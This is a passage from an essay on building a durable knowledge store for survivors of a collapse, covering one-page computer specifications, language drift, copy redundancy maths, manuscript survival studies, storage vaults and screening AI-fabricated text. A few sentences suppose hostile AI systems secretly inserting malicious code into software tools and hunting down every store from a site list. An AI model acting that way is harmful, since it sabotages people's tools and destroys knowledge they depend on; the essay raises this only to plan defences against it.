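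A more recent attempt had similar problems. *Cuneiforth* is a small programming system for a closely related machine, packaged as a disk image for a finder with "a modest amount of programming experience". *Implementing Cuneiforth VM with Sixel graphics in Zig 0.16.0* (2026) recounts how one programmer got it running from its one-page picture. Under one incorrect rule on the page, the counter moves on by four except after codes 1 and 2, which can jump elsewhere. But code 2 jumps only if a certain box holds zero, so a machine that followed the page exactly would repeat the same instruction for ever if the box held anything else. The page also left unclear what happens when a multiplication gives a number too big for its box.

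All these programmers had modern computers, years of experience and the internet, so survivors should expect to need at least an hour. Nguyen and Kay's own example, the Smalltalk system, may never have reached a finder. Sitaker could not find a released copy, and a contributor to the enthusiasts' discussion searched for anyone running it on Chifir and found nobody.

IOCCC's *Award* (2025), a page from a contest for deliberately baffling programs, describes a later and even simpler design, a machine with one instruction. It subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. A program that imitates this machine takes only 366 characters of code, yet it runs the Linux operating system. Its designer believes that someone a thousand years from now could rebuild it in under an hour from instructions on a napkin. That seems optimistic, because the six steps of the basic rule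 leave out the clock, keyboard and screen, which Linux needs.

In 2020 GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, stored 21 terabytes of public code in its Arctic Code Vault, on 186 reels of piqlFilm in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. Each reel carries a guide in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish that people can read with a magnifier.

| | Nguyen and Kay's disk | Arctic Code Vault |
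|---|---|---|
| What it preserves | One working program with its tools | Source code for a huge number of projects |
| What the guide explains | How to build a small imaginary computer | What the archive holds and how to turn the film's patterns back into files |
| What the reader must supply | A reading device and any programmable computer | A scanner, a computer, and the languages and other software that each project needs |
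| Main weakness | Small errors in the description can stop everything | Most of the code won't run without a great deal of other software |

GitHub also planned a Tech Tree, a set of readable works on computing and the technologies behind it, for people who had no suitable computers. That is closer to what a recovery store needs, since most survivors would find more use in a book about pumps than in a pump controller's source code.

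A recovery store should therefore use a one-page computer sparingly, for a decoder and perhaps a few simulators, and survival instructions should not depend on it. The computer's description should include test cases with answers. Sitaker suggests that a program imitating it could run to just under eight pages and still take only an afternoon to write, so there is room to define every case.

The one-page computer would also be useful to survivors who had stopped hostile AI systems late. They might fear that their tools for building software were secretly adding malicious instructions. Two groups could each build the small machine from the printed page, on different equipment, and compare the results. Sitaker notes that independent versions defeat this kind of attack.

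### Languages that change or disappear

Panigrahy points out that English books from a few hundred years ago are hard to read. How much this matters depends on how long the store goes unread. Most readers can follow Shakespeare, who wrote about 400 years ago, with some notes. Chaucer, from 200 years earlier, is much harder, and an English text from the year 1000 looks like a foreign language. The four cases mostly involve gaps of days to several generations, so survivors are more likely to find a store written in a language they never learned than in one that has changed beyond recognition. Technical words could be forgotten sooner, because people stop using "router" or "antibiotic" once they have neither.

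Parallel texts, which give the same passage in several languages, let a reader work from a known language to an unknown one. The Rosetta Stone carries a decree from 196 BC in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts. Scholars could read the Greek, and in 1822 Jean-François Champollion used it to work out how hieroglyphs represent sounds. His knowledge of Coptic, a later form of Egyptian, also helped.

The Rosetta Disk applies the same idea to about 1,500 languages. According to Momméja, it includes translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Book of Genesis, lists of basic words, and notes on grammar and pronunciation. That averages about nine pages per language, which might be enough to identify a language and start learning it. A reader still couldn't follow a medical manual, because the Declaration teaches words like "dignity" and "tribunal" but not "boil" or "fever".

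A script may remain undeciphered if too little text survives. Linear A, from Bronze Age Crete, survives in about 7,400 signs, which would fill less than four modern pages. Nobody can read it, and scholars have no long passage with a translation. Even when people know the letters, they may not understand the language. Etruscan, from ancient Italy, has an alphabet that came from Greek, so people can pronounce nearly all of its roughly 13,000 inscriptions. But most are short, many just record names on tombs, and very few have a parallel text, so longer passages are still partly obscure.

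Scripts can sometimes be deciphered without a parallel text. Michael Ventris did this in 1952 with Linear B, a related Cretan script, because there were many more tablets and the language turned out to be an early form of Greek. A recovery store in a major modern language would have both advantages, since its 40 core books contain about four million words and some descendant or relative of the language would probably still be in use.

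The core is the best parallel text for a store. If two or three language editions have the same pictures, page numbers and sentence order, a reader can compare them and learn the words for "boil" and "fever" in context. This requires little extra, because a store that follows the earlier plan will have these translations anyway. An offline language model might help too, but readers should be able to use the books without one.

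Readers who know none of the languages would have to begin with a picture primer that puts a word beside each drawing, starting with objects, then numbers, then actions such as pouring and cutting. Someone who reads from right to left would misread a strip of a sick man drinking medicine and recovering as a healthy man drinking it and falling ill. Numbering the panels helps only if the reader knows the numerals. Drawing a process that cannot reverse, such as a candle burning down, along the top of every strip would show the order better. Pictures can show someone washing their hands, but they cannot explain why people should.

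### Warnings about buried nuclear waste

The closest official work on this problem concerns nuclear waste, which can stay dangerous far longer than any government has lasted. From 2011 to 2018 the Nuclear Energy Agency, a branch of the OECD, ran a project on keeping records, knowledge and memory of waste repositories across generations. Its members grouped 35 possible methods under nine headings, including archives, markers, time capsules, education and international agreements. They concluded that no single method was reliable enough and recommended using several that support one another.

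They also designed a key information file for each repository, a short document in a standard format. It should tell a general reader what is buried, where it is, why it is dangerous and where to find out more. Copies should go to many places. A much larger selection, the set of essential records, is for people with the skills to check the site's safety or dig up the waste.

A recovery store can copy this structure, with its starter book as the short file and the full store as the essential records. It could also copy the wide distribution, since a town hall or school with no room for forty books could still keep a few sheets explaining what the store is for and how to begin.

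There is little evidence that the nuclear plan works, because nobody can test it over centuries. Repository owners also expect working institutions to have decades to spread the file, whereas a recovery store might have to work after one bad year. The two also have opposite aims, since a waste repository needs to keep people out.

Warnings can also attract attention. In the early 1990s a team at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States proposed marking a waste site with frightening faces and a message that "this place is not a place of honor". Zander Rose, the former Long Now director, told Scientific American that a seal asking people not to open something is the worst choice, because thieves take it as proof that there is gold inside. A recovery store should have a plain list of contents on the outside, because thieves have less reason to smash a box if they know it holds only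 books and film.

People may also understand a message but ignore it. Scientific American reports that hundreds of stones along Japan's north-eastern coast mark where past tsunamis reached, and that people mostly ignored them before the 2011 disaster. The stone in the village of Aneyoshi gave a simple instruction not to build below it. The village had built its houses above the stone, and the 2011 wave did not reach them.

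### Drafting the first two pages

The following outline is for two pages written on steel or fired ceramic and placed at the top of a sealed box. The test reader is an imaginary farmer, born after the collapse, who can add and read English but has never used a computer.

Page one, in letters about five millimetres high:

1. "Anyone may open this box and use what is in it. It holds books, film and a disc that teach people how to make things and stay healthy."
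2. "Boil water before you drink it. Wash your hands with soap after using the toilet and before touching food. Living things too small to see cause many illnesses."
3. Groups of one to ten dots, each with its numeral and its name.
4. A line exactly ten centimetres long, with its length beside it.
5. "Begin with the red book. You need only your eyes and daylight."
6. The same text in two neighbouring languages, line by line.

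Page two:

1. One sentence in four sizes: "If you can read this line, you can read the film." The smallest is the size of the letters on the film.
2. A drawing of a person holding film up to the sky with a lens close to one eye.
3. The five-square code, with its values and a table of letters.
4. A worked example: the squares for S, O, A and P make 19, 15, 1 and 16.
5. A word to decode, with squares that make 23, 1, 20, 5 and 18. The answer, WATER, is at the foot of the page.

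The farmer would have no trouble with the advice on water or with the dots, which need no explanation. Other parts would cause problems:

| Where the farmer gets stuck | Why | Change to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| "Film" and "disc" | The farmer has never seen either | Draw each one beside its name, at full size |
| "Ten centimetres" | The farmer measures in hands or feet | Add "Use this line to measure everything in the books" |
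| The smallest sentence | The farmer has no lens, or does not know which object it is | Tie a lens to the page and draw it in place |
| The five-square code | The farmer can solve it, but may think the books are in code too | Move it to the disc's label, under the words "Only for people with a working computer" |
| Black and white squares | A worn plate could make them look alike | Use holes and solid metal, which people can also feel |

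The idea of tying the lens to the page follows a story in Scientific American. During a flood in 1936, workers in Lowell, Massachusetts, had to release a huge gate that nobody had used for 84 years. In the gatehouse they supposedly found a sledgehammer below a sign telling them to take it and hit the pin. The journalist heard this on a tour and could not confirm it, but keeping a tool next to its instructions makes sense even if the story is false.

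Moving the code leaves half of page two empty. The best use for the space is a small map of the box showing which book covers water, food, illness and childbirth, because a farmer with a sick child needs that much sooner than an explanation of binary numbers.

The makers should also watch people use the pages, because imagining a reader won't reveal everything that would confuse a real one. A suitable goal would be that someone who has never seen the store can, within half an hour and without help, find the advice on clean water, open the right book and read one line of the film.

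## Deciding how many copies to make and where to put them

Even a steel page that anyone can read is lost if a landslide buries the only box, so planners have to decide how many copies to make and how far apart to keep them. Simple probability shows how much extra copies help and when they stop helping.

### Copies that fail separately

Suppose each sealed copy has a 1 per cent chance, which is a round guess, of being destroyed each year by fire, flood, theft or construction work, and that losing one copy makes no other loss more likely. The probability that one copy lasts 200 years is then 0.99^200, or about 0.13. The chance that ten copies are all destroyed is 0.866^10, or 24 per cent, which leaves a 76 per cent chance that at least one survives. Each further copy adds less than the one before, and raising the chance that at least one survives to 99 per cent takes 33 copies.

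With caretakers, the text is more likely to survive, and far fewer copies are needed than if they were left unattended. If people visit four copies every ten years and replace any that have perished, the text is lost only if all four perish in the same decade. Each copy has a 9.6 per cent chance of perishing within ten years, so the chance of losing all four is about 1 in 12,000 per decade, and the text has a 99.8 per cent chance of surviving for 200 years.

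That figure depends on visits continuing for two centuries. If a collapse ended them after 100 years, the four copies would go unvisited for the next century, and the odds would fall to 84 per cent.

The number of copies needed also depends on how soon people need the store. Twenty years after it is sealed, a single copy has an 82 per cent chance of being intact, and with three copies there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one is. After a digital shutdown or a sudden loss of AI, people would want answers within days or years, so a few copies would be enough as long as people could reach one.

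### One event that destroys them all

Real copies share some dangers, so a single event could destroy them all. If the chance of such an event over the 200 years is 5 per cent, the chance that at least one copy survives cannot exceed 95 per cent, even with a million copies. Besides war, the cause could be faulty glue used in every copy, a government order to hand copies in, or caretakers everywhere throwing out an edition that looked out of date. A hostile AI system that obtained the list of sites could send people or machines to all of them.

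Spreading copies across regions reduces the risk that one event destroys them all. If one event can reach all 36 sealed copies, the text has a 94.5 per cent chance of surviving. Putting six copies in each of six regions, each facing an independent 5 per cent danger, raises that chance to 99.2 per cent with no extra printing.

A copy that nobody finds is as useless as one that burned. Let s be the chance that a copy survives, f the chance that people find a surviving copy in time to use it, c the chance of an event that destroys everything, and n the number of copies. The chance that the store helps anyone is

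(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − s × f)^n].

The table assumes that people find half of the surviving sealed copies, which is another guess.

| Arrangement | Survives 200 years | With a 5 per cent shared danger | Survives and someone finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sealed copy | 13% | 13% | 6% |
| 10 sealed copies | 76% | 72% | 48% |
| 33 sealed copies | 99% | 94% | 85% |
| 4 attended copies | 99.8% | 95% | 95%, because the caretakers know where they are |

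If people found only one surviving copy in ten, ten sealed copies would have a 12 per cent chance of helping. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that each discovery is independent of the others. If nobody remembers that such stores exist, people may find none of them.

### Noticing damage and repairing it

So far a copy has been either intact or gone. Baker and colleagues added latent faults in a 2005 model of two copies. People lose the text when the second copy fails before they have repaired the first. The average time until that happens is

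T = αV²L² ÷ [(V + L) × (R₁L + (R₂ + D)V)].

V is the average time before a copy suffers a visible fault, and L is the average time before it suffers a latent one. R₁ and R₂ are the times needed to repair visible and latent faults, respectively. D is the average time before anyone notices a latent fault, which is half the interval between checks. The correlation factor α is 1 if the copies fail independently. If α is 0.1, a second fault tends to arrive ten times sooner after the first than it would if the copies were independent.

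The formula is based on the period after a first fault when a second fault would cause loss. This period lasts as long as the repair if the first fault is visible, and also includes the time before anyone notices if it is latent. The chance of a second fault in that period is roughly the length of the period divided by the average time between faults. Multiplying this chance by the rate of first faults gives the rate of loss, and T is one divided by that rate.

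Baker and colleagues considered a server disk with a visible fault every 1.4 million hours on average, a latent fault every 280,000 hours, and repairs that take 20 minutes. If nobody checks for latent faults, the data last 32 years on average, and the chance of losing them within 50 years is 79 per cent. Checking three times a year raises the average to about 6,100 years and cuts the 50-year risk to 0.8 per cent. With the same checking but α at 0.1, the risk is 7.8 per cent. They used a shortened formula that leaves out visible faults. The full formula gives about 5,100 years and a risk of 1 per cent for independent copies checked three times a year.

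The exact numbers are unreliable because α is so uncertain. Baker and colleagues calculated that it could plausibly be as low as two millionths. They concluded that detecting faults quickly, repairing them quickly and keeping the copies independent matter most. Better equipment helped much less. One expensive drive cost about 14 times as much per byte as an ordinary one but reduced the expected number of unreadable bits over five years only from eight to six.

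Applying the formula to paper is an extrapolation, but it shows how much caretakers could gain from more frequent checks and faster repairs. Suppose two printed copies each suffer an average of one visible and one latent fault per century, and a replacement takes a year to print. If the copies are checked every ten years, the chance of losing the text within 200 years is 24 per cent. Checking every year reduces this to 10 per cent, and also keeping spare volumes, so that repairs take three months, reduces it to 4 per cent.

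Later studies of drives support the model's conclusion, but not all of its input figures. In 2007 Bianca Schroeder and Garth Gibson reported that large computer centres typically replaced 2 to 4 per cent of their drives a year, although manufacturers' data sheets implied less than 1 per cent. Lakshmi Bairavasundaram and colleagues followed 1.53 million drives for 32 months and found latent faults in about 3.5 per cent, fewer than the 8 per cent that Baker's figures imply. But a drive with one such fault was much more likely to develop others. Google engineers reported in 2010 that about 37 per cent of server failures came in bursts that hit at least two machines. Estimates that assume copies fail independently will therefore be too optimistic.

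Quick repair can be dangerous because, as Baker and colleagues warned, a faulty or compromised repair program can spread damage while seeming to fix it. Kyoto University's backups spread deletions in much the same way. Checking sealed copies can also harm them, because people have to open the box and handle the contents. A planner could set aside a few copies for inspection and leave the others sealed.

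The independence of the copies also depends on who manages them. Baker and colleagues praise the British Library for ensuring that no single administrator can affect more than one copy. They think this works better than requiring two people to approve each dangerous action, since in a crisis both are likely to have the same mistaken idea.

### Whole copies or pieces

Large computer systems often save space with erasure coding, which splits data into pieces so that any sufficient number of them restores the whole. For example, the numbers 12 and 30 can be plotted as heights at positions 1 and 2 on a graph. The straight line through them reaches heights of 48 and 66 at positions 3 and 4. Each of four sites then stores one of the four numbers. Two points fix a straight line, so any two sites can recover the original pair. Someone who has only 48 and 66 sees a rise of 18 per step and counts back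 to 30 and 12. The four numbers use as much space as two whole copies of the pair, but the data survive the loss of any two sites instead of any one.

Engineers replace the line with more complicated curves to get schemes in which, for example, any 10 of 16 pieces are enough to recover the original. This takes 1.6 times the space of the original and tolerates six losses, while four whole copies take four times the space and tolerate three. The space saved is worth having for a collection of films and encyclopedias whose keepers replace lost pieces promptly.

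In a sealed store, whether to keep whole copies or split them into pieces depends on the risk at each site. A planner with enough material for ten whole copies could instead make 100 pieces, each a tenth of the size, any ten of which are enough to recover everything. If each site has a 1 per cent yearly risk of loss, the pieces have an 88 per cent chance of preserving the contents for 200 years, against 76 per cent for the whole copies. If the risk is 1.5 per cent, the pieces have about a 2 per cent chance and the whole copies 39 per cent. With so many pieces, a small increase in risk can turn likely success into almost certain failure, and nobody knows the real risk well enough to rely on it being low enough.

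If the text were split into coded pieces stored at different sites, survivors would have to visit ten sites, carry the pieces to one place and do a great deal of arithmetic before they could read anything. A whole copy still has readable pages even when half of it has rotted. Splitting the text saves space, but the text of a thousand books is so small that the saving hardly matters, so a sealed store should use whole copies.

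### What happened to medieval books

Medieval manuscripts offer a test of these calculations, because a text from before printing survives only if one of its handwritten copies does. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many medieval tales of heroes and knights have been lost. It counts 799 surviving works in 3,648 manuscripts, in six European languages, and uses a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they failed to see. If many works survive in only one manuscript, others probably survive in none.

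The method estimates the number of missing works by squaring the number found once and dividing by double the number found twice. Here that is 326² ÷ (2 × 143), or about 372. This implies that roughly 1,170 works once existed, of which 68 per cent survive. A related calculation suggests that there were once about 40,600 manuscripts, of which 9 per cent survive.

If copies had been lost independently and every work had had the same number, more works would have survived. There were about 35 manuscripts per work, and if each manuscript had a 9 per cent chance of surviving, 96 per cent of works would have survived. The actual figure was 68 per cent, which is what one would expect if each work had only 12 copies.

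This is partly because scribes copied a few favourites many times and most works rarely. The French tales survive in 1,473 manuscripts of 222 works, and the Irish ones in only 449 manuscripts of 188 works. Yet Kestemont and colleagues estimate that 81 per cent of the Irish works survive and only 54 per cent of the French, which they link to copies being spread more evenly across the Irish works. The Irish case is another reason for every host of a recovery store to print the same core.

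Unlike sealed boxes, manuscripts also multiplied, because scribes copied them. In 2005 the earth scientist John Cisne modeled them as a population in which each new copy is a birth and each destroyed copy is a death. If births are b times as likely as deaths, a text that starts with n copies dies out with probability 1/b^n. Cisne fitted the model to the surviving copies of four textbooks by Bede, an eighth-century English monk. The fit suggested that births were 15 to 30 times as likely as deaths and that about two in seven ninth-century copies survive. He concluded that most of the leading technical works then circulating in Latin have probably survived.

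The historian Georges Declercq replied in *Comment on "How Science Survived"* (2005) that the model seriously underestimates the losses. The model implies that just under 300 copies of Bede's main textbook existed in the ninth century, but the Carolingian empire, which covered much of western Europe, had about 880 cathedral and monastery libraries, many of which owned several copies. Old booklists also show heavier losses than the model implies. One of the 109 books that a church in Bruges listed in about 1265 survives, as do 14 of the 232 listed at Egmond Abbey in the Netherlands in about 1400.

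Declercq reports that scholars can still identify more than 6,000 medieval books from some 500 libraries in Britain, and that nearly half of them come from just 14 libraries. A book's chance of survival depended heavily on which building it was in, so ten copies spread across ten buildings protect a text much better than ten copies in one. Losses were also uneven over time, since centuries of war in places such as the Rhineland wiped out whole collections.

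Readers' habits also destroyed books. Declercq explains that most manuscripts from before about 750 disappeared once their script became unfamiliar. Heavy use destroyed many early printed books. *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (Camps and Randon-Furling, 2022) cites estimated losses for editions printed in Venice, from 73 per cent for a law book on parchment to 99.3 per cent for popular tales of chivalry. A practical handbook carried to the field and the forge could wear out just as fast, so each site should have a reading copy and a spare that stays in its box.

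The assumed loss rate of 1 per cent a year is within the range of estimates from the same research, but that range is too wide for anyone to rely on ten copies. Camps and Randon-Furling report the historian Eltjo Buringh's estimate that about 25 per cent of manuscripts perished per century, or 0.3 per cent a year, with individual institutions ranging from 3 to 71 per cent per century. In *On the Transmission of Texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) simulated thousands of Old French texts and got the best match with history when half of all manuscripts perished every 40 to 60 years, or 1.2 to 1.7 per cent a year. At Buringh's average, at least one of ten copies would almost certainly survive 200 years, but at 1.5 per cent a year the chance is 39 per cent.

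In the 2025 simulation by Camps and colleagues, 40 to 50 per cent of works and about 1 per cent of manuscripts survived. When they applied the ecologists' method to their simulated texts, it made survival look twice as high as it was, so Kestemont's figures may be too high. Their simulation is also imperfect, because popularity was more uneven among real works than among simulated ones.

The average manuscript in that simulation was copied twice. At that rate, a text that starts with one copy has an even chance of dying out, and a text that starts with ten has about a 1 in 1,000 chance if the copies' fates are independent. The front page of a sealed store should therefore include a request for whoever opens it to make two copies and take them somewhere else, even though copying by hand will introduce errors.

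### Real places

Several organisations already keep records in places they expect to outlast ordinary buildings. Piql runs the Arctic World Archive in the Svalbard mine that holds GitHub's code, and also stores film there for other customers. Germany's Barbarastollen, a former mine tunnel near Freiburg, holds microfilm of the country's most important archives in sealed steel barrels. It held film of some of Cologne's records when that city's archive collapsed. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints keeps more than two million rolls of microfilm, mainly of family records, in tunnels it finished in the 1960s at Granite Mountain, near Salt Lake City.

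The table rates how well each kind of site would suit a recovery store. These ratings are inferred from location and ownership, because no collapse has tested any of the sites.

| Site | Independence | Access after a collapse | How survivors would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic World Archive | Far from cities and most wars, but one company runs it | Very poor; it needs a ship or an aircraft | From the news, or from customers' records |
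| Barbarastollen | Deep in rock, and separate from the archives whose records it copies | Fair for people in south-west Germany | From officials, local memory and protection signs at the entrance |
| Granite Mountain | Deep in rock, with one owner and staff | Good for people in Utah if the owner opens the doors | From church members all over the world |
| Ordinary libraries | Many owners, buildings and climates, but similar habits of discarding old books | Best; most towns have one | They know already |
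| The Moon | Complete, for any disaster on Earth | None without a space programme | From books on Earth, if those survive |

The present contents of the three vaults would help little with making soap or running a waterworks, and none of the vaults was built to teach such skills. A recovery store could still use places like them, because the full store would take up little room on microfilm.

The Arctic site's remoteness makes it safe but hard to use. Code for Thought's *Data on ice*, the notes to a 2026 podcast with the archive's founders, mentions that the Global Seed Vault is on the same island. One invasion or one closed shipping route could therefore cut off copies stored at both sites. Tromsø, the nearest city on the mainland, is about 950 kilometres away. Svalbard's few thousand residents import nearly all their food, so they would probably leave early in a collapse.

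Unlike the others, the Barbarastollen has special protection under the 1954 Hague Convention, a treaty on cultural property in wartime. Three blue and white shields mark the entrance so that armies will stay away, and they also show survivors where to look. The shields would not stop a hostile AI system, which would have no reason to respect a treaty.

Libraries protect copies less well than vaults do, but there are many more of them. Even if a thousand libraries each took a printed core and lost it at the worst rate in the Venetian figures, about seven copies would remain after five centuries. The main danger they share is that librarians remove books nobody borrows, and hardly anyone would borrow a recovery manual in good times. It would help if each library promised in writing to keep the set and put the reason on a label. Libraries already cooperate on digital texts through LOCKSS, a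 system that checks their copies against one another.

### The Moon

The Moon is the only site on the list that would escape any disaster on Earth, which is why Musk and others favour it. Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (2026) describes Musk's planned archives as durable physical records engraved in stone or something similar. If that is accurate, it partly answers the objection that Musk had not named a medium, since engraved stone needs no electricity, but it leaves open how people would get access to the archives.

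A lunar copy would add little for survivors on Earth. It matters only if every copy on Earth has been lost, which had a 5 per cent chance in the example above. If survivors then had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the Moon in time for the text to help, the lunar copy would raise their overall chance of having a useful copy by 0.05 percentage points. A society that could fetch it would already have recovered most of what a store teaches.

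*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* avoids this problem by proposing an archive for settlers already on the Moon, who would maintain it and use it to restart civilisation there or elsewhere. The archive would not need a medium that lasts for ages or a way to send its contents back to Earth. The paper acknowledges that the plan depends entirely on whether the settlement can support itself, and nobody lives on the Moon yet. It also suggests that countries share the project so that it is less likely to become a target in a war between great powers, which is good advice for a store on Earth too.

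Cost will also limit lunar stores for now. InternetUA cites an engineer's estimate of more than $900,000 to launch a tonne of equipment into space, and landing it on the Moon costs far more. An engraved disk weighs very little, so a lunar copy is a reasonable extra, but only once the copies on Earth are in place.

### Telling people where the copies are

According to the lunar proposal, survivors who do not know about a store on Earth may take a long time to find it. Publishing a map solves this problem, but looters, hostile officials and any AI system that can read the map could also use it to find the store.

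A compromise would be to publicise the copies in libraries, schools and town halls, which are numerous enough that losing some does little harm, and to keep the sealed copies off any online list. Each public copy would include a printed list of the two or three nearest sealed ones, with directions from lasting landmarks such as a river bend or a hilltop. Someone who captured one copy would learn of only a few others. Local people could walk from one site to the next, and a plate on the wall of the hospital or town hall could show them where to start.

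Directions like these could help as much as dozens of extra copies. With six copies in each of six regions, and people finding half of the surviving copies, the store helps 90 per cent of the time. If better directions let people find nine in ten, it would help almost 99 per cent of the time. Matching that by printing more would take about 66 sealed copies instead of 36.

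## Keeping false text out and detecting alterations

A wrong drug dose becomes more dangerous with every copy, so editors have to check a text before anyone prints it. Afterwards, the keepers need a way to detect whether anyone has altered it. The first check matters more, because comparing copies cannot reveal a mistake that was already in the master copy.

### What AI has added to papers and books

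Language models let authors produce fluent mistakes in bulk. False references are the easiest of these to count, since a cited work either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. A small share had always failed to match any database, usually because of formatting or an obscure source, so they measured the rise in failures above the level before late 2022. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 references to non-existent works in 2025.

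That is well under 1 per cent of references in most fields, but the false ones are spread thinly over many papers, so an editor cannot avoid them by rejecting a few bad authors. Journals also miss most of them. The researchers traced 2,241 biology preprints (versions posted before review) to the published articles and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references were still there. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, a surgery paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fake. This worries doctors because trials cite earlier studies, reviews combine the trials, and treatment guidelines cite the reviews, so an invented study can end up supporting the advice a nurse follows (Fortune, 2026).

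Text can cite a real source that doesn't support it. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, ran 3,078 of its participants' new articles through a detector, which flagged 178 as AI-written. About half the staff then spent a month reviewing those articles. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), only 7 per cent had invented sources, but more than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. An editor who checked only that the sources existed would have accepted most of the articles.

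Omissions are even harder to find. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, repeatedly retrained language models on medical notes that earlier versions had written. After four rounds, the generated X-ray reports in their sample never mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. The experiment was harsher than real life, because the models were small and saw no new human notes after the start. Still, such a report would not look wrong to a reader.

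Libraries have bought similar material by accident. American Libraries' *Books by Bots* (2025) describes a Virginia librarian who ordered a children's book about rabbits that said they make their own clothes. She suspects AI wrote it. The New York Mycological Society warns people to buy mushroom-foraging guides only from known authors, because a mistake can kill. Established authors can also publish false text. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* contained invented and misattributed quotations, according to the OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026). Northeastern Global News reports that Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and that he took full responsibility.

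A store that uses AI to translate its core books faces the same risk. English Wikipedia banned chatbot text in March 2026 but still allows AI-assisted translation. The head of OKA, a group that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles, told 404 Media that errors occur despite human review. Some of the worst cases came from translators who produced unusually large amounts of text for the hours they worked. A store could log each translator's output and hours, and recheck the work of anyone who seems too fast.

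### Text from before late 2022

Editors could avoid much of this by accepting only text published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Low-background Steel* (2025) introduces a website where John Graham-Cumming, a former chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, lists such collections. They include a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg, and the code that GitHub stored on Svalbard. The name refers to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Later steel contains traces of fallout, so makers of sensitive radiation detectors have salvaged old metal from sunken ships.

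*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* (Burden, Chiodo and colleagues) warns that anyone can change a file's date stamp, so the stamp does not prove a text's age. Researchers who need human writing use better evidence. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of AI-written marketing, took 2,250 company blog posts from dated copies in the Wayback Machine. The Russian collection in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) includes a text as human only if it appeared before January 2022 and two independent methods confirm the date. That cutoff is safer than ChatGPT's release date, because companies were already selling access to language models before then. A recovery store could confirm a text's date with a library's acquisition stamp in a printed copy and an entry in a bibliography from another publisher.

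A strict cutoff would exclude a lot of useful knowledge. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* cites an estimate that 89 per cent of biomedical papers at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Most of those papers may be sound, since an author can use AI just to tidy the English, but an editor who rejected them all would have almost no recent medical research to include. The store would also lack manuals for any pump or transformer installed since 2022, and the gap would widen every year.

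Old texts can be wrong too. Old first-aid books told readers to cut a snakebite and suck out the venom, which does more harm than good. A cutoff date keeps out one kind of error, so it is a good default for subjects that change slowly, such as smelting, carpentry or arithmetic. Newer medicine and plant manuals need closer checking.

### Why style is weak evidence

Even experienced readers may fail to distinguish machine prose from genuine prose. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a language model only on texts from 1800 to 1875, then gave two English scholars ten of its paragraphs and ten from genuine sources such as Dickens, Trollope and parliamentary reports. The scholars wrongly attributed the text to a machine in 9 of their 20 judgements on genuine paragraphs. One rejected a Dickens passage because "brick-and-mortar" sounded like a phrase from the 1990s, and accepted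 a machine-made passage about a country parish because he found it boring enough to be authentic.

Two readers and 20 paragraphs are too few to give a reliable error rate. The scholars also knew that some passages were fakes, which may have made them suspicious. One of them spotted all ten machine passages but also rejected real ones.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains why better detectors of machine-written text cannot eliminate all errors. Suppose only three texts were possible. People write them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and a machine writes them 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the time. If people and machines write equally often, the best strategy is to call the first text human and the third machine-made, and to guess about the second. This strategy is still wrong 35 per cent of the time. In general, the lowest possible error is half the overlap between the two sets of probabilities,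 and it reaches zero only if no text could come from both. A store's instructions would probably overlap a great deal, since a nurse and a chatbot might both write "boil the water for one minute".

A detector's warnings are less reliable when AI-written texts are rare. In Schnell's example, a detector flags 95 per cent of AI-written texts and 5 per cent of human-written ones. If 100 of 10,000 texts are AI-written, it flags 95 of them and 495 human-written texts, so a flagged text has a 16 per cent chance of being AI-written.

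Detectors can also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. Schnell describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 exam essays by people writing in English as a second language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as AI-written, but only 11.6 per cent after ChatGPT had enriched the vocabulary. A store that used such detectors to screen pages commissioned from farmers and nurses around the world could reject work by people whose knowledge it needs.

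Detectors have improved since then. Wiki Education uses one called Pangram, which correctly classed as human every edit the organisation's students made from 2015 to the release of ChatGPT. But in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

Schnell proposes recording how people produce a text while they are producing it. Schnell wrote the article proposing this with help from a language model and lists what each contributed, which is more useful than a label of "human" or "AI". Such a record can be false or incomplete, so someone must also check the content.

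### A rule for accepting texts

The rule below combines provenance with expert checking. One step comes from Wiki Education, which uses Pangram only to choose text for closer scrutiny and then asks the contributor to quote the passage that supports each claim.

1. Get the text from its author, its publisher or a library's own copy. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly tells researchers to use its catalogue instead of a chatbot's list of reports, according to Paul, in *Librarians can’t keep up with bad AI*.
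2. Record where the text came from, who has handled it and which tools, including AI, they used. Refuse anything without a traceable author or organisation.
3. If the text's age is a reason to trust it, find two independent proofs of the date.
4. Ask an expert to list what each chapter should cover before reading it, then look for gaps.
5. For every statement that could injure someone if it were wrong, ask the expert to find the supporting passage in the source and copy it beside the statement. A colleague who has not seen those notes recalculates every dose and quantity.
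6. Set aside whatever fails, and keep a note of the reason. A detector can move a text up the queue but cannot approve or reject it.

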